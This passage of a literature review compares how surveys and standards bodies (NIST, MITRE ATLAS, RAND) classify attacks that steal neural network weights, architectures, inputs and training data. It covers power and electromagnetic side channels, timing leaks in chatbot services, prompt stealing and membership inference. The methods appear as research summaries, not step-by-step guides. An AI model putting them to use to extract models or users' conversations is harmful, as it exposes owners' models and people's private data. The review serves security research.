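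They also say that shared resources leak a network's structure but never its weights, because the weights usually do not affect how the program runs. Oliynyk and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion about software access. This conclusion fits most of the attacks, but exceptions existed before either survey appeared. Méndez Real and Salvador mention two attacks from 2020 on networks on ordinary computer processors. One recovered a small network's parameters from its timing when the layout was already known, and the other did so by monitoring the cache. Sanjaya and colleagues add a case in which power readings taken through software helped an attacker extract all the parameters of a network inside a protected area of a processor.

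Mohammadi and colleagues divide leaks more finely, into six sources. The sixth is context switching, when a graphics processor alternates between different customers' programs. Their taxonomy also records whether the attacker is passive or active, whether access is physical or remote, which hardware is attacked and what the attacker wants. For each source, they first chose highly cited or foundational papers, then recent ones, then papers on different hardware, and stopped at about 30 to 40. The result is a sensible introduction, but the number of papers under each heading is not a measure of how much research exists.

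Their summaries need checking against the originals. They describe only two power or electromagnetic studies in detail. One is the SoK by Horváth and colleagues, which they present as a single attack that recovers a network's architecture, then its parameters, then its inputs. A reader could conclude that one team stole a complete network from a commercial chip. Horváth and colleagues did run experiments on such a chip, but they used simulation to study errors in recovered parameters.

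The other study, BarraCUDA, is an attack that recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a small NVIDIA graphics processor, using about 15 million recordings taken over ten days. Mohammadi and colleagues deserve credit for reporting these figures. They also say that side channels in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, remain largely unexplored, though their bibliography includes three papers from 2025 on cache, power or heat leakage from such models.

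### Six axes for power attacks

Sanjaya and colleagues replace a single sorting rule with six. They describe each piece of research by:

- the application under attack
- the platform that runs it
- the probing interface, which may be physical, remote or software-based
- the power model, which is the attacker's assumption about how data affect power use
- the method of analysis
- the level at which any countermeasure works, from the algorithm down to the circuit

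The third axis classifies attacks more clearly than the word "physical" does elsewhere. Of the 15 machine learning attacks in Sanjaya and colleagues' table, five used physical measurement, five used sensors built into a shared FPGA, and five read power figures that the computer makes available to software. They conclude that software and remote attacks have become the most common, mainly because modern machines provide so many power readings. They expect physical attacks to become more common again as more small devices run their own models.

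The scheme makes it easy to compare an attack on a neural network with one on an encryption chip, since both have a platform, an interface and a power model. It is less useful for judging model theft. None of the six axes separates architecture from parameters or inputs, so the table needs an extra column for what the attacker extracted. It also has no column for what the attacker knew beforehand or how well the attack succeeded.

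### What the attacker wants and already knows

Horváth and colleagues make those missing columns the centre of their classification. They sort by objective first, then by the attacker's knowledge, the type of network, the platform and the kind of analysis. Of their 27 papers, 16 recover at least part of an architecture, 11 recover parameters and five recover inputs. (Some papers have two objectives.)

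Their threat model has a general part and a part that depends on the objective. Every attacker is near a device that has no countermeasures, can record and analyse its power use or emissions, and has access to an identical device for practice. The last requirement is stricter than in Méndez Real and Salvador, who treat prior study of an identical device as something only certain attacks need. Beyond these general capabilities, an attacker may need some or all of the following knowledge:

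| Objective | What the attacker may need to know already |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The size and values of the input |
| Parameters | The size and values of the input, the architecture, the chip's hardware design |
| Inputs | The size of the input, the architecture, the parameters |

Recovering the architecture requires the least prior knowledge. Of the 12 papers that recover only the architecture, five assume no specific knowledge and seven assume the attacker knows the input. All 11 parameter attacks assume known inputs. Four of them first work out the architecture and the other seven take it as given, so an attack that recovers the parameters often starts from an architecture the attacker already knew.

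The weights recovered by parameter attacks vary widely in precision. In some networks each weight is a single bit, and the best attack on these recovered every weight correctly. Other networks store weights as 8-bit whole numbers or as longer decimal values, and an attacker may recover only the first seven or eight bits of the longer values. Horváth and colleagues state the format, and usually the number of bits recovered, for each parameter attack.

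The surveys are detailed enough to check against one another, and their entries do not always match. In 2018, Wei and colleagues recovered images of handwritten digits from the power use of an FPGA. Liu and colleagues say that the attacker knew the network's structure and the image size but not the network's parameters. Horváth and colleagues agree in their table, but in their text they count the attack among those that take parameters into account. Méndez Real and Salvador list the parameters as known in their table but mention only the structure in their text. To judge whether the attack is realistic, a reader has to check the threat model in the original paper.

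Méndez Real and Salvador list a 2020 attack by Yu and colleagues as recovering a model's architecture and weights, while Horváth and colleagues list it as recovering only the architecture. The weights belonged to a substitute model that the attackers trained, whose accuracy was 1.1% to 26.2% below the original's.

The second case is a 2021 attack by Maji and colleagues. Horváth and colleagues list its target as an FPGA, but Méndez Real and Salvador list it as microcontrollers. Méndez Real and Salvador add that the attack depends on timing individual operations, which may be possible on a microcontroller but not on a chip that performs many operations at once. If they are right, listing the target as an FPGA makes the attack look more widely applicable than it is.

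### Testing the claims about architecture

In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador listed general weaknesses in the research. Few papers described their networks and implementations well enough for others to repeat the work. Most used simple image datasets, and many attacks relied on a feature of one chip or design. One group needed 100,000 power recordings to recover nine weights. Some measures of success also required comparing the stolen weights with the originals, which a real attacker cannot do.

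Horváth and colleagues also tested some of the attacks' assumptions. Every architecture-extraction attack in their review assumes that the network follows a common design. For example, the attackers typically consider only four activation functions and assume that kernels are square. These assumptions are reasonable for most networks, but some networks use non-square kernels, and a wrong guess about one layer can spoil the rest of the reconstruction.

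The difficulty is that different kernels can require nearly the same amount of work. Suppose that a kernel of height k<sub>h</sub> and width k<sub>w</sub> moves s pixels at a time across an image of height i<sub>h</sub> and width i<sub>w</sub>. The number of positions it occupies is

C = ((i<sub>w</sub> − k<sub>w</sub> + 1) / s) × ((i<sub>h</sub> − k<sub>h</sub> + 1) / s)

and the number of multiplications is M = k<sub>h</sub> × k<sub>w</sub> × C. On an image 224 pixels square, with s = 1, a 1 × 4 kernel has 49,504 positions and a 2 × 2 kernel has 49,729. Both kernels contain four weights, so the totals differ by less than half a percent. When Horváth and colleagues measured the emissions of a commercial chip running each, the recordings looked almost the same, apart from a slight difference in timing.

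They then compared a 3 × 4 kernel with a 4 × 3 kernel on a 28 × 28 pixel image. Both require 650 positions and 7,800 multiplications, but the emissions differed enough to tell the kernels apart. Published attacks could misidentify an unusual network, but an attacker who considered more kernel shapes might avoid the mistake.

### Why small errors matter

The more serious doubt is whether attackers can recover parameters beyond a network's first layer. Except in work on single-bit networks, most researchers had recovered weights only from that layer and inferred that they could recover the rest. The evidence for small networks was encouraging. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, the copies made by Batina and colleagues lost on average 0.01% of the original's accuracy for a simple network and 0.36% for a deeper one. Méndez Real and Salvador added that no one had yet evaluated the method on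 larger networks.

Horváth and colleagues explain why success in the first layer may not carry over to later ones. To recover the second layer's weights, an attacker has to know its inputs, which are the first layer's outputs, and calculates them from the recovered first-layer weights. Any error in those weights therefore distorts the evidence about the second layer, and errors in both layers distort the evidence about the third.

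They illustrate the growth with MobileNet, an image-recognition network designed for phones and other small devices. Suppose that errors in the first layer average zero and have variance σ². Each value in the second layer depends on 27 kernels from the first. The variances of independent errors add, so the accumulated error has a variance of about 27σ² and is typically √27, or roughly five, times as large as an error in the first layer. The calculation is simplified because it gives every error equal weight, while a real network magnifies some errors and suppresses others.

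Horváth and colleagues then simulated how much error a finished copy can tolerate. They added random noise to the parameters of four networks trained to sort small colour pictures into ten categories, and tested the results. They measured the damage by the correlation between the original and altered parameters, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly. MobileNet needed a correlation above 0.9994 to keep its accuracy above 77.80%. They considered 99.75% the best achievable extraction accuracy, so they judged that existing methods could not recover a usable MobileNet.

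That conclusion is narrower than it may appear. With independent noise, a correlation of 0.9994 means that the typical error is about 3.5% of the spread of the weights, not that 99.94% of the weights are right. If the 99.75% figure is also a correlation, the corresponding error is about 7%, so attackers would have to halve their errors, which would be a substantial improvement but is not obviously impossible.

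The required precision also varies between networks. A copy of MobileNet needed 99.95% precision to stay above 80% accuracy, but a copy of DenseNet-121 needed only 99.7%, which is below the level that Horváth and colleagues said attackers could already reach. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers and MobileNet has 27, so depth alone does not determine how fragile a copy is. Among three versions of ResNet, though, the deeper ones were more sensitive.

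The simulation is also limited because Horváth and colleagues added noise directly to a complete set of weights, rather than extracting the weights layer by layer and observing how the errors grew. It therefore shows how inaccurate weights affect a copy, while the argument that errors accumulate rests on the calculation. The simulation also measures accuracy, not fidelity.

Horváth and colleagues note that an attacker could use even imperfect parameters to find inputs that fool the original model, a task in which small errors may matter little.

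The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. If each weight can take 256 values, nine weights have 256<sup>9</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, possible combinations. Known attacks avoid this by treating the weights one at a time, which leaves only 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates, and the work grows in proportion to the number of weights. Horváth and colleagues still consider this a heavy computational load for networks with millions of parameters, and they complain that most papers hardly discuss it. An attacker with enough time and money could handle this load, but more computing power alone would not stop errors from accumulating.

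These findings describe the field in 2024. The attacks in the review targeted three older families of network, and none targeted transformers or the diffusion models that generate images. Horváth and colleagues also expected attackers to benefit from an 8-bit number format that chip makers were promoting. The format leaves fewer possible values for each weight, which could make extraction faster and reduce the accumulation of errors.

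### Reading the user's input

Recovering a user's input to a network is harder in one respect than recovering the weights. The weights stay the same, so an attacker can measure the leakage from their use millions of times, but a frame from a security camera passes through the network only once. Attacks that reconstruct exact input values compensate by assuming that the attacker knows the architecture and parameters. If the attacker had to extract the parameters first, any errors in them would carry over to the reconstructed input.

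Horváth and colleagues asked whether an attacker with no knowledge of the network could learn something about an input without recovering all of it. They recorded a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it classified handwritten digits, and trained a second model to guess the digit from each recording. The model was right for 88.6% of the 1,000 test recordings, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Accuracy was highest for zeros and ones, at about 98%, and was about 79% for fives and nines. Simple inspection of the recordings did not reveal the digits.

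The experiment shows that a network's emissions can reveal something about private inputs even if its owner has kept the design secret. The test was easy, however, with only ten possible answers and thousands of labelled recordings for training. Those recordings came from the same board as the test recordings, so the result does not show how well the attack would work on a second device. The attacker learned which digit the input showed but did not recover the image. Several of the same researchers later returned to the subject in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025).

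Horváth and colleagues use "inputs" to mean data that a finished model receives in use, and their taxonomy excludes training data. They mention membership inference and model inversion only as possible later attacks using stolen parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the SoK for a broader definition that includes data used in training, but the SoK does not support it, and none of the attacks they describe in detail recovers training data. A reader relying on their definition could therefore mistake evidence about a camera's current picture for evidence about the pictures used to train its model. Research on side-channel leakage about training data has begun to appear, as in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026).

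## Surveys of training-data extraction and what they say about side channels

Most attacks on training data work through a model's answers. A language model may repeat a passage it has memorised, and many models answer more confidently about records from their training data than about new ones, so an attacker may need only the API. Surveys therefore sort these attacks mainly by what the attacker learns about the data and how much of the model's output the attacker sees. They have no main category for power or electromagnetic measurements, and the term "side channel" often refers to something other than a leak from a chip.

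### Where training data belongs

Rigaki and Garcia (2023), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, divide attacks into four types:

- membership inference
- reconstruction, in which the attacker recreates training examples or their labels, fully or in part
- property inference, in which the attacker learns a fact about the dataset that has nothing to do with the model's task, such as the ratio of women to men among a hospital's patients
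- model extraction

They treat model inversion and attribute inference as kinds of reconstruction, which avoids most of the disagreement over those terms. Within reconstruction, they separate attacks that recreate an actual record from those that produce only a typical member of a class.

Rigaki and Garcia concede that model extraction is strictly an attack on the confidentiality of the model. They include it because other researchers usually group it with privacy attacks, and because stealing a model's capabilities may count as a breach of privacy. That group also includes membership inference, which works better when a model *overfits*, or performs much better on its training data than on new data. But overfitting makes a model harder to copy, probably because the model has memorised examples that the attacker does not have.

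Membership inference is the most common subject in their survey, with 22 of the 53 papers in their table (41.5%), followed by reconstruction with 16 (30.2%) and model extraction with 15 (28.3%). At one point, they give the total as 47 instead of 53. Oliynyk and colleagues found more than 100 papers on model extraction and its defences in the same year, so the low share here reflects the survey's scope.

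Zhao, Li and colleagues, who wrote the survey that sorts model extraction by information channel, also wrote *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025). They reverse the arrangement here by dividing model extraction into copying a model's abilities, extracting its training data and stealing prompts, such as the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. They argue that everything a model has learned comes from its training data, so recovering that data takes something from the model.

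The argument is reasonable, but it does not match the survey's opening threat model, in which the attacker wants to train a substitute that imitates the original model. Someone who extracts a stranger's phone number from a chatbot has not built a substitute and may not want to. Stolen prompts don't fit that threat model either, because a prompt is an input and not part of the model.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a March 2026 survey of large models that people adapt to many tasks, classifies training-data extraction and model extraction separately. It sorts attacks into four groups by direction: data to data, data to model, model to data, and model to model. Training-data extraction, model inversion and membership inference run from model to data, while model extraction runs from model to model. The survey also describes how one attack affects another. For example, poisoned training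 data can make membership inference easier, and a hidden backdoor can make a model harder to copy.

The surveys therefore classify the same attack differently. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data. Zhao and colleagues count this as model extraction, but the 2026 survey separates training-data extraction from model extraction. Adding up the "model extraction" papers from both surveys would therefore combine different kinds of attack.

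### What counts as extraction

The surveys also differ on how closely an output has to match the training data. Ishihara (2023), in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, reviews more than 100 papers, starting from the GPT-2 study and the work that cites it, and compares their definitions of memorisation. Write f for the model, p for a prompt and s for a string of text. (Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Three of the definitions are:

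- *k-eidetic memorisation*: some prompt p makes the model output s, and s appears at most k times in the training data.
- *Memorisation with k tokens of context*: the training data contains p followed by s, p is k tokens long, and the model continues p with s when it always chooses the most probable next token.
- *Approximate memorisation*: the model continues p with a string that is similar enough to s on some chosen measure.

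Suppose that each word is one token and the training data contains "the spare key is under the blue pot" twice. If the model continues "the spare key is" with "under the blue pot", it has memorised those words with four tokens of context. If those words appear nowhere else in the training data, they are also 2-eidetic memorised. The letter k counts tokens of context in the first definition and copies in the second, so the same value of k can mean different things in two papers. If the model writes "under the blue plant pot", only the approximate definition can count it as memorised. One group of researchers set the similarity threshold by looking at examples and using their judgement.

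Carlini and colleagues distinguished training-data extraction from model inversion by requiring extraction to recover exact text, while inversion could produce an approximate result. Ishihara concludes that the difference has shrunk now that researchers also accept approximate matches as extraction.

The amount of text a model reproduces also depends on how much context it receives. In one test Ishihara describes, a model with 6 billion parameters correctly continued 33% of passages from its training data after a prompt of 50 tokens, and 65% after 450. A model from the same family with 1.3 billion parameters scored 40%, compared with 6% for a GPT-2 model of the same size. This gap suggests that most of the matches came from memorisation, not from the text being predictable.

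Extraction and membership inference overlap in practice. According to Ishihara, most studies follow Carlini and colleagues in first generating many candidate texts and then using membership inference to decide which of them came from the training data. A common measure for the decision is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, it is

P = exp( −(1/n) Σ log f(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>) )

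where f(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>) is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 1/100, it is 100. An unusually low value suggests that the model has met the text before. The attacker can calculate it only if the service returns probabilities, and Ishihara notes that many services return only text.

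Average accuracy can make membership inference look more useful than it is, because most records an attacker might test were never in the training data. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 records are members, and that an attack correctly flags 80% of the members but also wrongly flags 20% of the non-members. It flags 800 members and 19,800 non-members, so fewer than 4% of the records it flags are members. For this reason, Ishihara repeats a recommendation by Carlini and colleagues to report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members.

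The choice of test records can also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that early tests on large language models often took members and non-members from different periods, so an attack could succeed by recognising the age of a text. In stricter tests, existing attacks did no better than guessing on the huge collections used for initial training, most of which a model processes only once. Attacks work much better on the smaller datasets that companies use to adapt a finished model, because the model usually processes those several times. More recent attacks on initial training data have had some success by combining evidence from a whole document.

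### How hardware leakage drops out

None of these definitions mentions the machine that runs the model, and the surveys leave it out for different reasons. Rigaki and Garcia limit their survey to "unintentional information leakage" about the data or the model, and explicitly exclude attacks on the infrastructure that hosts either one. A chip's power draw is an unintentional leak, so their description would cover it if it didn't come from the infrastructure.

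The survey's definition of model extraction has the same effect, because it includes only black-box attacks, in which the attacker starts with no knowledge of the parameters, architecture or training data. The survey covers work from 2014 to 2022, yet the 2019 electromagnetic attack by Batina and colleagues is not among its 53 papers. The labels "black-box" and "white-box" would not describe that attack well in any case, because they are based on what the attacker knows about the model and not on whether the attacker can get near the device.

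Ishihara describes an attacker who works with generated text and, where available, its probabilities. The attacker's access ranges from full knowledge of the model to seeing only its final answers. The discussion of attacks and defences does not cover side channels. Ishihara warns that a private model might leak to the public, which would immediately give attackers full knowledge of it, but does not discuss hardware as a source of the leak.

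Zhao and colleagues define training-data extraction by a formula that leaves no room for hardware signals. For a model M and a set of prompts P, the extracted data is

E(M) = { d ∈ D<sub>train</sub> : sim(M(p), d) > τ for some p ∈ P }

The set contains every training example d that closely resembles the model's answer to at least one prompt p, where sim measures similarity and τ is the threshold for a match. Because the attacker's only evidence is the answer M(p), the formula doesn't cover some of the attacks listed under it, such as one that reconstructs training data from internal values that computers exchange while training a model together.

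They mention physical access in their discussion of architecture and parameters, where they warn that an attacker may be able to handle a phone or other small device that runs a language model. They don't specify what the attacker would measure, and their section on training data contains no similar warning.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* puts side channels in its data-to-data group, among attacks on encrypted data. Its examples are timing and memory access, which can weaken the secrecy of an encryption key. Attacks on training data belong to the model-to-data group, which covers what an attacker can learn from a model's outputs or internal representations. Of the schemes here, this one would be the easiest to extend to hardware, since an attack that used power consumption to learn about training data would still fit the model-to-data group.

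| Survey | Where training-data extraction belongs | Where leakage from the machine comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Rigaki and Garcia | Privacy attacks, mostly under reconstruction | Excluded, along with other attacks on infrastructure |
| Ishihara | The subject of the whole survey | Not part of the attacks described |
| Zhao and colleagues | A type of model extraction | Physical access, as a threat to architecture and parameters |
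| *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* | Model to data | Timing and memory access, as threats to encryption keys |
| Du and colleagues | Risks from training data, sorted by stage of learning | Timing and network traffic, as threats to users' conversations |

### Side channels around language models

Du and colleagues devote a section to side channels and describe three types. They treat side channels as a risk of chatbots and similar systems, separate from the leakage of training data.

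The first relies on the time a model takes to answer. Many services speed up a large model by letting a smaller one draft several tokens, which the large model then checks. Predictable text passes the check more often and arrives sooner, so response times can reveal the topic of a private conversation.

The second type, cache timing, involves a cache of intermediate results from earlier prompts, which has little to do with the processor caches in *Cache Telepathy*. If a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the service can reuse the stored results and respond faster. An attacker who notices the faster response can learn how another customer's prompt began, and perhaps reconstruct the rest.

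The third type, which Du and colleagues call keylogging, uses the size and timing of encrypted packets travelling between a user and a chatbot. These can reveal token lengths, from which an attacker may be able to work out some of the text. The attacker must observe the network traffic but does not need access to the user's device.

All three are software-observed side channels, and none involves power or electromagnetic emission. They expose users' conversations with a chatbot rather than its training data. This distinction is less clear elsewhere in the survey, because Du and colleagues also count examples in a prompt and documents retrieved while answering as data at risk during "in-context learning". Someone who steals those documents obtains private data that the model may never have been trained on.

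In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) connect side channels with training data, but they use the term differently. They define a privacy side channel as any case in which the components around a model let an attacker learn "significantly more information" than the model alone would reveal. These components include software that prepares inputs and filters that remove duplicates from the training data, block certain outputs, or reject suspicious queries.

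Some of these components exist to protect privacy. For instance, a service may use a filter to stop its model from repeating training data word for word, but an attacker who sees that a passage was blocked learns that it was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this leak to determine the training data cutoff date of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They also showed that a similar filter on a public language model could reveal private cryptographic keys from its training data, even if the model had not memorised them. They assumed that the attacker already knew the text before the key.

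Removing duplicates creates another leak, because whether one record stays in the dataset can depend on whether a similar record is there. An attacker can contribute a near copy of someone's photograph and, by finding out whether the copy was kept, learn whether the photograph was in the dataset. The attacker has to be able to add data before training and query the finished model. The leak also defeats differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any single record has little effect on the trained model. The guarantee applies to the training step, but removing duplicates beforehand can let one record determine whether several others reach that step.

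Some filters that reject suspicious queries compare queries from different customers to recognise coordinated attacks, so an attacker can send a query and learn from the response whether another customer has sent a similar one. As with the chatbot attacks, the victim is a user rather than someone whose record is in the training data.

Oliynyk and colleagues' rule for classifying model extraction would make most of these attacks query-based, since the attacker only sends inputs and studies the responses. Debenedetti and colleagues agree that their attacks need neither physical access nor fine measurements. They call them side channels by analogy with cryptography, where the term also covers error messages that can undermine a secure cipher.

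Under their definition, deciding whether something is a side channel requires comparing what it reveals with an estimate of what an equally capable attacker could learn from the model alone. A hardware side channel, by contrast, is defined only by where the signal comes from, however little it reveals.

Even their term "physical side channel" is broader than usual, covering not only power and electromagnetic signals but also cache timing, switching between programs on a graphics processor, and fault injection. Their list of what physical attacks had recovered includes architectures, weights and users' queries, but not training data.

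### Learning about membership from hardware

More recent studies connect hardware leakage with training data through membership inference, which is different from extracting the data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' scans and installs it in a scanner. Someone who reconstructs one of those scans from the model has extracted training data. Someone who already has a scan and learns that the hospital trained the model on it has inferred membership. Someone who finds out what the scanner is examining now has recovered an input, which may never become training data.

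*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied a component for matrix calculations that Intel builds into some of its server processors. The processor saves energy by turning off parts of this component when it is idle, and turning them back on takes time. An operation that normally takes about 50 processor cycles can take 20,000 after a long enough pause. A program can therefore time an operation to tell whether another program has used the component recently. Power management causes the delay, but the attacker measures time, so GATEBLEED is a software-observed timing channel and would not belong in a count of attacks that measure power.

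The timing reveals membership only if the model does different amounts of work for different inputs. The target was a small 24-layer Transformer that could stop after the twelfth layer if its prediction confidence was already high. Confidence tends to be higher on training data, so members of the training set cause more early exits. The attacker needed to run a program on the same processor core and make the model process the record in question, but didn't need special privileges or access to the model's outputs.

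The attack correctly classified 81% of the records. It found 78% of the members and wrongly flagged 16% of the non-members. With equal numbers of each, about 83% of the flagged records would have been members. Kalyanapu and colleagues report that 89% were, which implies that about 62% of the test records were members. Labeling every record a member would then have been correct about 62% of the time, so the attack may improve on guessing by less than it first appears.

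GATEBLEED also says that its attack rivals or exceeds earlier ones that needed the model's confidence scores, but it reports no results for an attack of that kind on the same Transformer, which would be the fairest baseline. Its higher scores are for tasks that reveal how a model processes its current input, not what data it was trained on: 99.72% for detecting whether an image classifier had stopped early, and 100% for identifying which of two subnetworks had processed an input.

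The evidence for power side channels is more recent and has better baselines. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, published in October 2026, tested small image classifiers on two microcontrollers. It shares two authors with Sanjaya and colleagues' survey of power attacks. The attacker had physical access to the device and could submit an image and record the power consumption, but could not see the model's answer. The attacker also knew the network's architecture and each image's correct label, and had an identical device to practice on and separate data of the same kind as the training set.

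The researchers compared the power attack with two attacks that used the model's outputs, one using the probability of every label and the other only the predicted label. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows four of the results for one of the microcontrollers. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CINIC10 contains small photographs.

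| Network and images | Power only | All probabilities | Predicted label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CINIC10 | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.896 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.619 | 0.658 | 0.528 |
| Convolutional, CINIC10 | 0.742 | 0.857 | 0.798 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.582 | 0.609 | 0.511 |

The power attack had a higher AUC than the label-only attack in 11 of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and microcontroller. It looks weaker on the measure Carlini and colleagues recommend. When each attack could wrongly flag at most 1% of non-members, it found more members than the label-only attack in only three of the 16 combinations. In its best case on the microcontroller in the table, it found 19.7% of the members, compared with 39.3% for the attack that saw all the probabilities.

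The strongest results also came from a poor model, a fully connected CINIC10 network that classified 93.9% of its training images correctly but only 19.0% of new ones. Guessing among the ten labels would give 10%. An attacker who could see the network's answers and assumed that every correctly classified image was from the training set would be right 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the power attack. The power attack's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.685 when tested only on images that the network had classified correctly, so much of what it detected was whether the network had made a mistake.

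Training on more data weakened the attack, as the findings on overfitting in Rigaki and Garcia would suggest. For the fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the attack's AUC on the same microcontroller fell from 0.794 with 200 training images to 0.568 with 5,000. Power measurements therefore seem to be another way to observe a weakness that the model already has. They matter most when a device hides its outputs, because attacks that rely on those outputs no longer work.

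The researchers describe their attack as the first to infer membership on small devices solely from power measured with instruments. They cite earlier work that used response times or the activity counters in a graphics processor. Another 2026 attack read energy use through Android's own software instead of instruments, so it belongs with the software-observed side channels. Its attacker also had to contribute samples to the training data.

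The researchers also used the power recordings to predict which label the fully connected CINIC10 network had assigned to the current input. They were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always guessing the most common label. This is closer to the 2024 experiment in which Horváth and colleagues identified handwritten digits from a chip's emissions than to an attack on training data, because it works whether or not the network was trained on the image.

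## How standards bodies and policy analysts sort the same attacks

Academic surveys classify attacks mainly for other researchers, while standards bodies and policy analysts classify many of the same attacks for people who run AI systems or make rules for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is a taxonomy meant to give everyone the same terms. *ATLAS* (2020), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, catalogues how attackers operate. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the policy research organisation RAND, lists the ways to steal the weights of the most advanced models, so that their owners can plan security. These different purposes largely explain why the schemes put hardware leakage in different places.

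### Terms, incidents and plans

Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying computers to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They describe broad classes of attack because the field had produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. They leave aside how an organisation should weigh the risks.

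ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) groups attack methods, called techniques, by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, from preparation to damage. Version 2026.07 has 16 of these aims, called tactics, including "Reconnaissance", "Credential Access" and "Exfiltration" (getting stolen material out). MITRE also records incidents. Vassilev and colleagues cite one in which someone submitted many similar samples of a piece of ransomware to the malware-checking service VirusTotal, which then misclassified that ransomware family.

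ATLAS also includes attacks that no one has carried out. MITRE labels techniques "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", and reading a company's conference papers to learn how its AI works is only "Feasible".

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories. It included an attack if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to cases that were not public. RAND consulted ATLAS and a 2023 draft of the NIST taxonomy, but chose its own categories to focus on theft and to avoid extra terminology for readers outside the security industry. The list therefore includes bribery, armed break-ins and "Military takeover", none of which depends on how a model works.

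### Copying a model and recovering its data

Vassilev and colleagues' index to their taxonomy separates attacks on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative AI, such as chatbots. For predictive AI, it lists "Model Extraction", "Reconstruction", "Membership Inference" and "Property Inference" under "Privacy Compromises". These closely match the four types in Rigaki and Garcia's survey. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of a model's weights would be a breach of confidentiality in traditional cybersecurity terms, but they follow the machine learning literature in calling it a loss of privacy.

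They discuss model inversion under reconstruction but note that it cannot directly recover the training data. They use "training data extraction" only for attacks that prompt a generative model.

The generative part of the index is harder to use. It lists "Membership Inference" and "Data Extraction" under privacy, but has no entry for model extraction. The taxonomy covers model extraction in the section that "Data Extraction" refers to, alongside memorised training data and stolen prompts. A reader who relied on the index could conclude that model extraction threatens only predictive systems. Another entry, "Training Data Attacks", sounds like training-data extraction but refers to a passage about poisoning. NIST's page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an error on the first page of the index, but both problems are on the second.

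ATLAS distinguishes two ways of stealing secrets. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers private information obtained through a model's interface, and includes "Infer Training Data Membership", "Invert AI Model" and "Extract AI Model". Someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers uses this technique. The other technique covers conventional theft, such as breaking into a server and downloading the file of weights. PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via Cyber Means*, a third-party copy of the entry, calls these methods "traditional cyber means" and refers readers to ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

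This division suits a company investigating an incident, because the first attack leaves evidence in the record of customers' queries and the second in server and network records. The division is of little use for judging how good the stolen copy is.

MITRE's *Extract AI Model* also has a narrower meaning than "model extraction" usually does. The attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses the answers to train a substitute model that behaves similarly. Read literally, this definition excludes the equation-solving attacks of Tramèr and colleagues.

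RAND uses "Model extraction" for inferring a model's weights from its answers and "Model distillation" for training an imitation, so MITRE's "Extract AI Model" corresponds to RAND's "Model distillation". RAND's terms still overlap somewhat, since one of its examples of distillation is a study of "model extraction attacks". RAND also notes that Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for testing models, uses "model inversion" for the extraction of weights.

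| What the attacker does | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains an imitation on the model's answers | "Model Extraction" | "Extract AI Model" | "Model distillation" |
| Infers weights from the answers | "Model Extraction" | Not part of the definition of "Extract AI Model" | "Model extraction" |
| Decides whether a record was in the training data | "Membership Inference" | "Infer Training Data Membership" | Outside its scope |
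| Reconstructs training data | "Reconstruction" or "Data Extraction" | "Invert AI Model" | Outside its scope |
| Measures power or electromagnetic emissions | A method of model extraction | Not named in any tactic | "Side-channel attacks" |

The last column omits training data because RAND considers only the theft of weights. RAND argues that developers often collect training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less control over who else has it. That reasoning fits a large language model better than a model trained on one hospital's records.

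### Where leakage from the machine goes

Vassilev and colleagues briefly include power and electromagnetic attacks as a third method of model extraction, after direct calculation and training a copy. Read strictly, their scope would exclude these attacks, which exploit a chip rather than the statistics of learning. Their glossary defines a side channel broadly enough to cover running time, memory, power and electromagnetic emissions.

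Their two examples are an electromagnetic attack by Batina and colleagues on simple neural networks and an attack by Rakin and colleagues that used Rowhammer to help extract more complex image-recognition networks. Rowhammer disturbs a computer's memory by running ordinary software on the same machine. The glossary calls it "a software-based fault-injection attack", which Horváth and colleagues would exclude from side-channel analysis.

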